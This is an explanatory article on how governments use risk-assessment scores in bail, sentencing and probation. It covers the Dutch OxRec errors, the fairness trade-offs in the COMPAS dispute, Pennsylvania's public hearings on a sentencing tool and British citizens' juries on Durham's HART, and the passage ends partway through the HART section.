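# Public deliberation on government algorithms: citizens' juries, town halls and risk-assessment tools

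## What a risk score decides, and how the public can be asked about it

In public deliberation on government algorithms, members of the public meet to discuss, and sometimes help decide, how state bodies use formulas and computer models in decisions about people. Much of it concerns risk-assessment tools, which are formulas or models that score a person's chance of a future event, such as a new conviction, to inform an official decision. Judges, parole boards, probation officers and child welfare agencies all use these scores.

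Affected people are those a tool scores, and their families and communities. Governments and researchers have tried to give them and the wider public a say through citizens' juries, public hearings, task forces and advisory councils. Several steps in producing a score involve value judgments that statistics cannot settle, so what these bodies can usefully discuss depends on how the score is produced.

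### Where officials use risk scores

Many of these tools predict recidivism, or reoffending, which researchers measure by a recorded event such as a rearrest or reconviction within a set time. Officials may consult the score when deciding on bail, a sentence, a prisoner's security level or parole. D'Andrea and Christian (2025) describe these uses in *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario. They add that Canada's criminal courts and prisons had no AI-enabled tools of this kind, although they have long used older forms of risk assessment.

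Courts and parole boards across the United States use recidivism scores, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) note in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges one called the Public Safety Assessment when they first decide on release, according to *Triage Score* (2026). Michigan's prison service scheduled a 1 December 2026 pilot of a system that predicts violence by prisoners and helps set their security level. Officials expect its predictions to be about 30 per cent more accurate than current ones, but Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that they did not explain the figure in their announcement. In Catalonia, the law requires a risk assessment before anyone's final release from prison, and staff use a tool named RisCanvi, the subject of *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness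 in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

### From past records to an official's decision

The Dutch probation service began using OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) in 2018 and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch justice inspectorate examined the tool's code and history for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), which is detailed enough to follow the tool from start to finish.

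To build OxRec, researchers at the University of Oxford started with the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. They then chose two outcome variables, the recorded events the tool is meant to predict: violent reoffending and reoffending of any kind, each within one or two years. The Dutch version uses thirteen inputs. Five are the person's sex, age, time in detention, and present and earlier convictions for violence. The other eight are marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems.

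The weights came from Cox regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the rate at which an event occurs. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 to a person's total and being a woman subtracts 1.364. These numbers work as exponents, so drug misuse multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by about 1.5, and a woman's rate is about a quarter of that of a man with the same answers. A formula then converts the total into a probability.

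Cut points then divide the range of probabilities into risk categories. For reoffending of any kind within two years, OxRec's cut points are 30 and 50 per cent, so a person with a probability of 36 per cent counts as medium risk. The probation officer compares this category with their own judgement and writes advice, for instance to suspend part of a sentence on condition of treatment. The suspect, the prosecutor and the judge all receive the advice with the OxRec results attached, according to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms.

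A trial on 15,401 Dutch records showed that the Swedish formula greatly overestimated risk in the Netherlands. In response, the developers scaled every prediction by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights. From the first day, the probation service's software also applied the formula for prisoners to people who had not been in prison, and the reverse, and it used a wrong weight for drug misuse. The inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, some 2.9 million, through the correct version and the version in use. For general reoffending, the version in use put about 21 per cent of combinations in the wrong category, usually one that was too low. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real defendants put in the wrong category could have been higher or lower. The inspectorate reported in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) that the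 probation service had announced it would stop using the tool for the time being.

### Choices that data cannot make

Swapped formulas are mistakes, and an expert can correct them. Other steps have no correct answer in that sense.

One question for the public is whether to have a tool at all. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe a human check on algorithmic decisions. Green found that most research suggests people cannot do this checking reliably, and that the policies still lend legitimacy to flawed tools. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and adopt it only after public review and approval.

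Someone must then choose what the tool predicts. Builders can use only recorded events, and arrest records partly reflect where police were looking. The difficulty is greater in child welfare, where no agency can observe future maltreatment directly. Models instead predict a stand-in, such as a new referral or a placement in foster care within two years, as Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*. Because placement is itself an official decision, a model that predicts it is partly predicting the behaviour of the agency that will use it.

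The Swedish version of OxRec used migration background as an input. Its developers dropped this from the Dutch version because it could lead to discrimination, but they kept income and neighbourhood, which the inspectorate thinks could also do so. They also dropped severe mental illness because they had no Dutch data on it. The formula therefore treats everyone as free of psychosis and underestimates the risk for people who have it.

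Cut points depend on how bad each kind of error is. If an official considers it *c* times as bad to miss a future reoffender as to flag someone harmless, and flagging a reoffender prevents the harm, it makes sense to flag anyone whose probability of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the line lies at 50 per cent. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports published estimates of *c* from 2.6 to more than 15, which would put the line at about 28 per cent and 6 per cent for the same data. The Public Safety Assessment keeps its scores separate from the judgement about how bad each error is. It computes the scores the same way everywhere, from age and eight facts about criminal history, and each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning them into a recommendation, in line with local values.

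A high score can bring help or punishment. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allow judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. RisCanvi is based on a school of criminology that reserves the most intensive rehabilitation for people at the highest risk, and American federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to direct efforts to reduce risk. Help and punishment can conflict, as they do in Michigan's prisons. Prisoners at higher security levels there generally face tighter restrictions, and they have less access to vocational training and higher education than prisoners at lower levels.

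### One tool, two groups

Even when everyone agrees on the outcome variable and the inputs, a tool can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. For example, a tool might be used on two groups of 1,000 people, where 50 per cent of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B will reoffend. The tool performs equally well in both groups by two common standards: 70 per cent of the people it flags as high risk go on to reoffend, and it flags 70 per cent of those who reoffend.

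| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 350 | 610 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 350 of 500 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (about 13%) |

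The false positive rate is the share of people the tool flagged as high risk among those who did not go on to have the predicted event. The tool is more than twice as likely to flag someone in Group A who will never reoffend as someone in Group B who will never reoffend.

The gap is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, known as the base rate. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR, the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Chouldechova showed that the false positive rate (FPR) follows from these three:

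FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For Group A this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 3/7 × 0.7, or 30 per cent, and for Group B 3/7 × 3/7 × 0.7, or about 13 per cent. If the PPV is the same in two groups and the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

There are two ways to close the gap, and each has a drawback. The first is to raise Group B's false positive rate to 30 per cent while still catching 70 per cent of its reoffenders. The tool would then flag 210 people in Group B who would not reoffend and 210 who would, so a flagged person's chance of reoffending would be 50 per cent in Group B and 70 per cent in Group A. The second is to lower Group A's false positive rate to 13 per cent while keeping a flagged person's chance of reoffending at 70 per cent. The tool could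 then flag only about 214 people in Group A, and would miss 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders, up from 150.

Statistics can measure each of these drawbacks, but they fall on different people: harmless defendants who are flagged, victims of reoffenders whom the tool missed, and judges who can no longer read a flag the same way for everyone. The counts cannot determine whose interests matter most. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The ranking also depends on what a flag leads to. If it adds twelve months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve on average 3.6 extra months in Group A and about 1.5 in Group B. If it leads to a place on a training course, the same imbalance benefits Group A.

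### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict reached the wider public in 2016 through COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe. *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica had obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

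In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest (45 per cent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23 per cent). Among defendants who did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

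In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp replied that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. They tested calibration instead, meaning whether a given score corresponds to the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and COMPAS passed. Northpointe defended the tool using predictive parity, which requires that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in each group. In ProPublica's own counts, those rates were close, at 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

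Chouldechova's formula explains how both sides could be right about their numbers. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. With base rates that far apart, and roughly the same chance of a new arrest among flagged defendants in both groups, the error rates had to be unequal. A large imbalance remained even at a higher cut point than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg and colleagues, separately proves a similar result for scores as a whole, without any cut point.

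Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data to 45.1 per cent. With a consistent cutoff for screening dates, the rate was 36.2 per cent. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

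It is harder to know whether the base rates describe behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai stress that there are reliable figures for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in both Group A and Group B offend again, and that police detect five in six of those in Group A but only half of those in Group B. The records will then show base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example above, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore reject the common view that fairness constraints reduce accuracy. If the measure of error is biased, a drop in measured accuracy may not mean that the predictions are worse. They also report that models like COMPAS amplify racial bias already in the data. They used records that ProPublica assembled in one county, not the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS, so their findings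 are better evidence of how such models behave than of how COMPAS came to work as it does. Their opponents answer that Black defendants receive higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests, and that prior arrests do predict new ones. Both claims can be true, and someone must then decide whether arrest is an acceptable thing to predict.

### Forms of public involvement

Officials and vendors usually make that decision. There are several ways to ask the public about it, which differ in who takes part and how much participants learn before they speak.

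A mini-public is a small group, chosen by lottery or quota to resemble the population, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. A citizens' jury is a mini-public of roughly 12 to 30 people that meets for several days to answer a set question. The idea of having randomly chosen citizens make decisions goes back to ancient Athens. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) dates its revival to the 2010s and gives the Irish mini-publics on same-sex marriage and abortion as examples.

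Organisers commonly recruit members in two random draws. They first write to a large random sample of addresses, perhaps 10,000, and invite people to volunteer. Those who reply give their age, sex, education, ethnic background and district. The organisers then draw members at random from these volunteers, within quotas that match the census. If graduates are half of the volunteers and a third of the population, they get a third of the seats. The second draw cannot correct for traits that nobody asked about, such as trust in the courts or interest in attending meetings. Organisers often pay members and cover childcare and travel to make the pool of volunteers more representative.

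The meetings follow a sequence:

1. A facilitator explains the question and the rules of discussion.
2. Witnesses with differing views present evidence, and members question them. For a risk tool they might include a statistician, a judge, a victim of crime and someone who has served a sentence.
3. Members talk the matter through in small groups, where facilitators try to keep a few voices from dominating.
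4. The full group drafts recommendations, votes on them and records dissent.
5. The body that commissioned the exercise receives the report and, where it has promised to, replies in public.

Whoever sets the question and picks the witnesses has much influence before anyone speaks. If members are asked where to set a cut point, they have little room to answer that there should be no tool.

| Form | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
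|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-public | A group chosen by lottery or quota | Hear evidence and deliberate, often over several days | Joint recommendations |
| Town hall | Anyone who turns up | Ask questions and comment at an open meeting | Usually no joint recommendation |
| Public hearing | People who come to testify | Address the body that will decide, in a formal session that the law often requires | A record of testimony |
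| Advisory panel | Appointed members of a lasting body | Review an agency's proposals as they arise | Advice that the agency may refuse |
| Opinion poll | A random or quota sample | Answer fixed questions alone, without preparation | Percentages |

A poll of 1,000 people measures opinion to within about three percentage points. A jury of 25 would have a margin of error of at least about 20 points, even with a perfectly random draw, so its vote is a poor guide to what the country thinks. It can still provide people's reasons and some idea of what they conclude once they know how a tool works.

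A lottery also tends to miss affected people. If 2 per cent of adults have ever had a recidivism score, a randomly drawn jury of 25 has a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. Town halls and hearings don't select who attends, so they may attract the people with most at stake, along with organised groups and people who have a free evening. Some organisers of mini-publics call affected people as witnesses or reserve seats for them, though reserving seats makes the group less representative of the population.

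People often hope that all these forms will raise perceived legitimacy, the extent to which people accept a decision as rightly made. Researchers measure it with surveys, for example by asking whether respondents would accept an outcome they dislike. Perceived legitimacy is distinct from whether the decision was rightly made. The Dutch inspectorate judged the probation service to be open about its use of algorithms, yet the service's OxRec tool ran on swapped formulas. A survey could have found wide acceptance of the tool in any of the years when the formulas were swapped.

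Performative engagement is consultation that appears to give the public influence over a decision but cannot change it. Critics argue that officials can use it as cover for choices they have already made. Officials' intentions are hard to prove, but it is easy to check whether the agency had signed the contract before the first meeting and whether it was free to drop the tool afterwards.

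## Pennsylvania's public hearings on a sentencing tool

Between 2015 and 2019 the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that writes sentencing guidelines for judges, held 19 public hearings on a risk-assessment tool. When the hearings began, state law already required the commission to have such a tool. In the later rounds almost every witness opposed it. The commission rewrote the tool several times, partly in response, and then adopted it.

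### The law of 2010

Pennsylvania's legislature passed the law, Act 95 of 2010, after the state's prison population had quadrupled. Legislators wanted to give judges information to help them send low-risk people to alternatives to prison. *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, in the Pennsylvania Statutes, requires the commission to adopt a tool to help judges choose a sentence within the legal limits. Todd Stephens, a Republican state representative and the commission's vice-chairman, defended the idea in WHYY's *Can algorithms help judges make fair decisions?*, saying that until then each judge had decided "on a whim" when to ask for more information about a defendant.

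The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing must also publish each draft in the state's official gazette and hold hearings 30 to 60 days later, according to its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018). The law names eleven groups that must have a chance to testify, including district attorneys, police chiefs, public defenders, prison wardens and trial judges. None of the eleven represents people with convictions or victims of crime, who can testify only under the list's final entry, which covers any other interested person or organisation. An adopted tool takes effect after 90 days unless both houses of the legislature vote to reject it.

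The commission published its first draft in April 2015 and held three hearings. It published a second draft in April 2017 and held five more. Few people noticed, and at one hearing in 2017, three people testified to a nearly empty room.

### The hearings of June 2018

The third draft, of April 2018, contained ten scales. Nine estimated the chance of reoffending in general, each for current offences at a different level of seriousness. The tenth estimated the chance of a crime against a person, such as assault. The commission defined reoffending as any rearrest for a felony or misdemeanour within three years, or any return to state prison for breaking the conditions of release.

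Judges would have had to read a summary of each defendant's risk. The commission recommended that judges order a pre-sentence report for people with unusually high or low scores. Probation staff usually prepare these reports, which describe the offence and the defendant's background. The commission said judges should not treat the score itself as a reason for a longer or shorter sentence.

The commission scheduled hearings in Pittsburgh on 4 June, Philadelphia on 6 June and Harrisburg on 13 June, and planned to adopt the tool on 14 June, the day after the last hearing.

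In Philadelphia, 25 people testified over three hours, all against the tool, according to The Appeal's *The Danger of Automating Criminal Justice*. Mark Houldin, policy director of the city's public defender service, argued that the tool "predicts law enforcement behavior", because arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The commission's own analysis found that the tool rated Black defendants 11 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. Others objected to statistical prediction itself. Troy Wilson, a defence lawyer, likened it to sentencing someone on "mere chance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dozens of speakers at hearing assail Pa. plan to use algorithm* (2018). Officials from the district attorney's office also testified against the draft tool but offered to help develop a better one.

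Some witnesses had been in prison. Jondhi Harrell served 25 years for bank robbery and weapons offences and then founded an advocacy group for people leaving prison, as In These Times' *Jailed by an Algorithm* recounts. Harrell asked the commission not to reduce people's humanity to a number.

The unanimity is weak evidence of what Pennsylvanians in general thought, because anyone could attend, and many of the organisers who had recently helped elect a reforming district attorney, Larry Krasner, came to watch or testify. Nearly 2,000 people added their names online, according to New America's *Just How Transparent Can a Criminal Justice Algorithm Be?* (2018).

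Mark Bergstrom, the commission's executive director, replied that critics had mistaken the tool for one that dictates sentences. For instance, a high score might lead a judge to discover an addiction and choose treatment over prison. On the arrest data, he doubted that the commission could build the tool the law required without any criminal justice or demographic data.

On 13 June, as the Harrisburg hearing opened, the commission voted to put off its decision. Senator Sharif Street (2018), a commission member who opposed the draft, credited public scrutiny and the Philadelphia testimony for the delay. Bergstrom said the commission would use the time to ask critics for alternatives.

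### December 2018

The commission published a fourth draft in November. The draft now counted a rearrest as reoffending only if it led to a conviction, and replaced the nine general scales with one. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia community organiser, said the predicted gap between Black and white defendants had fallen from 11 to 4 per cent, but she remained opposed.

Five more hearings followed in December. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) describes more than two hours of testimony in Philadelphia. Stephen Kinsey, a Democratic state representative, spoke for the Legislative Black Caucus and promised a bill to repeal the 2010 mandate. Clarise McCants, of the advocacy group Color of Change, told the commission about her mother, who had tried to kill herself and her two children after years of abuse. Her mother could have received 20 to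 40 years in prison, but a judge gave her five years' probation and psychiatric treatment, and the family later reunited. McCants said that a judge who had seen her mother as a number would have kept her in prison.

A few witnesses proposed ways to keep a tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. officials spent 8 years developing an algorithm for sentencing* reports that Susan Lin, a civil rights lawyer, suggested using it only to divert people from prison. Philadelphia's mayor, Jim Kenney, considered this version flawed but believed that officials could use such tools fairly if they audited them, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Mayor Kenney Submits Testimony to the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission* (2018).

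Bergstrom thought much of the conflict came from poor communication, since critics and the commission both wanted sentences tailored to the individual and more use of alternatives to prison. He said the commission did not intend a high score to mean more prison, but he understood why people feared it would. Houldin answered that the commission's intentions would not determine how a judge responded to the words "high risk".

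### The Carnegie Mellon review

That same month the commission asked Carnegie Mellon University for an outside review. A team of master's students tested the November draft on the commission's data and made four recommendations in a May 2019 report. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) gives the commission's reply to each.

The students first advised using the tool only to identify low-risk people, because its high-risk predictions were wrong 48 per cent of the time. Houldin had made the same point in December, comparing the tool's accuracy to a coin flip. The commission rejected the advice and published these counts:

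| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower predicted risk | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
| Higher predicted risk | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |
| Total | 30,398 | 15,454 | 45,852 |

Of the people with a higher predicted risk, 52 per cent reoffended. The comparison with a coin toss understates the tool's performance, because flags assigned by coin toss would have been right only 34 per cent of the time, the reoffending rate for the whole sample. The 52 per cent also does not describe the people the tool labelled high risk, because the table divides the sample into two halves and the tool at the time gave that label to only about 16 per cent of people.

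The commission pointed out that the tool had correctly identified 77 per cent of those who reoffended and 64 per cent of those who did not. The second figure means a false positive rate of 36 per cent. The critics calculated their figure from the table's second row, while the commission calculated its figures from the columns. None of these figures determines how many false positives are acceptable at a sentencing hearing.

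The students also recommended dropping the scale for crimes against a person. Fewer than 5 per cent of people were convicted of such a crime within three years, so most high-risk predictions were false alarms. The commission, which had already stopped using the scale to identify high-risk people, agreed to drop it entirely.

A third recommendation was to raise the cut point for high risk from 10 points to 12. The commission had set its cut points one standard deviation above and below the average score, which put about 16 per cent of people in each outer category. Any cut point sets a ratio of false positives to false negatives. The commission preferred its statistical rule because it wanted to avoid a "political" choice about that ratio, but the rule only let it avoid discussing the choice. The commission still voted for 12 points, and the share of people labelled high risk fell to about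 4 per cent.

Finally, the students recommended removing sex from the formula. Witnesses had raised constitutional objections to it, and the commission had asked the students to examine its effect. Men reoffended more often than women (35 per cent against 26) and received one extra point. Without that point, the share of women rated low risk would have fallen from 30.5 to 17.3 per cent, with no change for men, so the commission kept sex in the formula. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Michigan, later told the commission that the Constitution forbids treating people differently by sex even where the statistics support it.

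### The last hearings and the vote

The Pennsylvania Bar Association had meanwhile voted unanimously to ask the commission to reject the tool. It added that if the purpose was to obtain more information, judges did not need to see the scores. The commission acted on this second point in its fifth draft, in July 2019, by removing the risk summary and all risk labels. The judge would see only a note recommending a fuller report on the defendant's risks and needs.

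The plan for county probation offices to write these reports with their own assessment tools drew new opposition. In *Statement of the AI Now Institute* (2019), the AI Now Institute and NYU Law's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law objected that counties used different tools, which they had adopted to manage probation caseloads, not to decide sentences. Philadelphia's tool reportedly used postcodes, which can act as a proxy for race. The two organisations wanted the commission to make its sentencing tool conditional on full funding for the reports.

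At the Philadelphia hearing on 20 August, Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the proposal "a racist tool". Kenney again asked for oversight and evaluation, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Mayor Submits Testimony to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing* (2019). The only witness in Harrisburg the next day was Dean Beer, chief public defender of Montgomery County, who worried about overworked probation offices and wanted the legislature to repeal the mandate.

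Stephens answered that it was "immoral" to base a sentence on the crime and the prior record alone, without asking what drove the person's behaviour. He said in WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* that the state did not have the tools to assess everyone in depth, and that the next best option was to identify people who would benefit from a more relaxed sentence or extra supervision. Bergstrom estimated that the plan would add about 10 per cent to county offices' work. The commission's own figure was 11 per cent, for counties that could move their existing post-sentencing assessments earlier. County probation chiefs still called the plan "an unnecessary burden".

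Even Stewart Greenleaf, the former Republican senator behind the 2010 law, opposed the draft. He urged the commission to adopt a tool only if it would significantly reduce imprisonment and racial disparities, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania's proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say* reports. The commission was also under time pressure because legislators had arranged to replace the governor's three appointees after this session, and several members were tired of the subject. On 5 September 2019, it adopted the tool by 7 votes to 2, according to WITF.

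Just before the vote, the commission dropped the plan for county probation assessments. The ACLU of Pennsylvania credited this to testimony and the thousands of people who had written in.

### What changed, and at whose request

Most of the changes that critics cared about came from testimony and written comments. The Carnegie Mellon review produced two changes, both concerning accuracy.

| Feature | Earlier draft | Adopted tool | Main source of pressure |
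|---|---|---|---|
| County of residence | Counted in the score | Removed | Public comment |
| Outcome variable | Rearrest or return to prison | Rearrest leading to conviction | Public comment |
| What the judge sees | Score, category and reoffending rates | A note recommending more information | Bar association and other critics |
| County probation assessment | Recommended for high and low scores | Removed | Public comment |
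| Scale for crimes against a person | Included | Removed | Carnegie Mellon review |
| High-risk cut point | 10 points | 12 points | Carnegie Mellon review |
| Sex | One extra point for men | Unchanged | Critics and reviewers both sought removal |
| High-risk category | Included | Kept, but hidden from judges | Reviewers and some critics sought removal |

Switching from arrests to convictions only partly answered the complaint about policing. A conviction requires more proof than an arrest, but it still begins with an arrest. The formula also continued to count past convictions. *Preliminary provisions*, in the Pennsylvania Code, lists distrust of the data and fear of racial bias among the concerns witnesses consistently raised. The commission replies in the same text that the tool is about equally accurate across racial groups and that its errors tend to underestimate the risk for Black defendants.

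Probation departments still received no additional resources for the reports that judges might order, and the commission never had the power to grant the most common request, which was to have no tool. Bills to repeal the mandate went to the legislature in 2019. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *SB474* (2019) had seven sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee. *HB1799* (2019), which would have struck the tool from the commission's duties, also did not become law.

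In *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), Asli Bashir praised the process as remarkably transparent but considered the result a mistake. Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines mainly address blame for a past crime, while the tool assesses the risk of a future one. Revising the formula could not resolve that conflict, and only the legislature could have acted on it.

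### The score and the note

The commission derived the points from the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006. Software automatically calculates the score, which runs from 0 to 18 and depends on age, sex, the number and types of prior convictions, the type of current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. A score below 5 counts as low risk, 5 to 11 as typical, and 12 or more as high.

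The tool weighs age heavily. People under 21 receive 5 points and people over 49 receive none. As a result, nobody under 21 can be classed as low risk, even with no previous convictions, although the legislature wanted the tool to find people who could safely avoid prison.

The judge sees neither the score nor the category. Under *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation* in the Pennsylvania Code, the sentencing form carries the words "Additional Information Recommended" for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. In the commission's sample, about 18 per cent of people were low risk and 4 per cent high risk, so a judge who took the note as a sign of high risk would be wrong about four times in five.

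*Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, in the Pennsylvania Code, states that courts "shall use" the tool for most felonies and misdemeanours since 1 July 2020. Cases in which drunk driving is the main offence are exempt. The tool's recommendation is advisory, but the judge must record whether the court received and considered additional information. The commission rejects any use of the tool to increase punishment.

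### Why judges ignored it

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 criminal court judges in five counties, probation officers and commission staff. About one in six of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. Two members of a group that campaigns against life imprisonment without parole, one of them formerly imprisoned, helped write the questions for judges.

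Only two judges said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a pre-sentence report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One judge refused to believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview to check.

The most common reason was that the note concerned a decision judges did not want to change. Some judges ordered reports after every trial, some only in serious cases, and some hardly ever. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, because in many counties they could learn the same facts by talking to the defendant. A report can also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a short sentence.

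Many judges also knew little about the tool. The commission had promised six months of training starting in January 2020, but staff told Pruss that the pandemic had disrupted it. Several judges could not find the note on the form, and nearly all had some misconception about the tool, such as believing it would show them a score.

Principled objections came third. About half of the judges feared that a formula would hide the defendant's humanity, much as Harrell and McCants had argued at the hearings. Others mentioned racial bias or trusted their own experience more. Most of the judges still favoured using data in sentencing, and a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of the criminal process.

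The interviews covered only fifteen judges, and Pruss had taken part in events organised by the campaign group. But judges interested in risk tools were more likely to agree to an interview, so the likely bias in the sample strengthens the main finding. The commission's own initial analysis in 2021 was consistent with the interviews, finding no effect on sentencing and no change in how often judges ordered reports. That analysis covered only the first months of use, during a pandemic that disrupted the courts, so it cannot show what happened later.

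### Whether critics made the tool useless

Pruss attributes part of the tool's disuse to its critics, who had persuaded the commission to remove the scores and risk distributions. The remaining note gave judges little information. More than half of the judges wanted information other than what they received, and some asked for what the commission had removed, such as the calculation or the words "high", "moderate" and "low".

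The dates suggest that the critics of 2018 and 2019 played a smaller role. The commission had already tied the tool to pre-sentence reports in its April 2018 draft, before the crowded hearing in Philadelphia, and the 2010 law had listed that use. Judges with settled habits about reports might have ignored the recommendation even if a score had appeared beside it. The failed training had nothing to do with concessions. Raising the cut point reduced the share of defendants who received a note from about a third to 22 per cent, but the reviewers had suggested that change.

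Other states offer some evidence of what a more visible tool might have done. In Kentucky, a pretrial risk-assessment tool led to a small rise in releases, which later faded. Judges there overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. Pennsylvania's concessions probably removed much of the tool's potential influence, but it is far from clear that this influence would have been good.

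Some opponents saw the weaker tool as a win. The day after the vote, Sassaman said it would be "considerably less damaging" than earlier versions, and the ACLU of Pennsylvania told its members that the commission had heard them. Opponents who wanted to keep risk scores away from judges at sentencing had succeeded.

Sassaman had also wanted a full investigation of every defendant's history before sentencing, but judges went on ordering reports as before. Witnesses wanted fewer people in prison, and the tool did nothing to achieve that either. In 2018 Sassaman had warned that such tools could give officials political cover for avoiding real reform. Pruss similarly argues that the adopted version satisfies the 2010 law and gives the false impression that the state has acted on mass imprisonment. The hearings prevented a possible harm, but nearly a decade of work went into a tool that few judges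 wanted.

### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The mandate was still in the state's statutes in September 2026, when the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still listed the tool as in effect. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB 1454* (2025) would have the commission write bail guidelines and would amend the rules on publishing its guidelines and the risk tool. The bill's title does not mention a repeal, and the bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in May 2025. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025), an article in the *Federal Sentencing Reporter*, describes continuing tension between algorithmic prediction and individual justice in the Pennsylvania case.

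The commission has also produced a new study, which it lists in *Reports and Publications* as a "revalidation" of the tool. A revalidation normally checks whether scores still predict reoffending in newer data, which would not by itself show whether judges have begun to read the note.

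## British citizens' juries on reoffending predictions, 2018 and 2019

Anyone could testify at Pennsylvania's hearings, and most of those who came opposed the tool. Two British exercises instead recruited small groups chosen to resemble the population and asked for their views after several days of evidence. In 2018 the RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce), a London charity, held a citizens' jury that examined a police tool in Durham, in north-east England. In 2019 juries in Coventry and Manchester voted on how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation of a computer's decision. One of their cases involved a tool much like Durham's.

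### How HART sorted suspects

After an arrest in England or Wales, a custody officer decides whether to hold the suspect, grant bail, prosecute or deal with the offence out of court. Urwin (2016) explains in *Algorithmic forecasting of offender dangerousness for police custody officers* that officers had a scoring guide for this decision, but it covered only the present offence. Durham Constabulary, a local police force, wanted to know what the suspect might do next, so it built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at the University of Cambridge.

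HART put each suspect into one of three groups. High risk meant a forecast of a serious offence within two years, moderate risk meant a less serious one, and low risk meant none. Suspects forecast as moderate risk were eligible for Checkpoint, a programme for people arrested for lesser offences. Participants signed a four-month contract with the police and avoided a criminal conviction if they kept to it, with help from a caseworker. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, reports in its article *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* that people in the high-risk group could not join and were likely to face prosecution.

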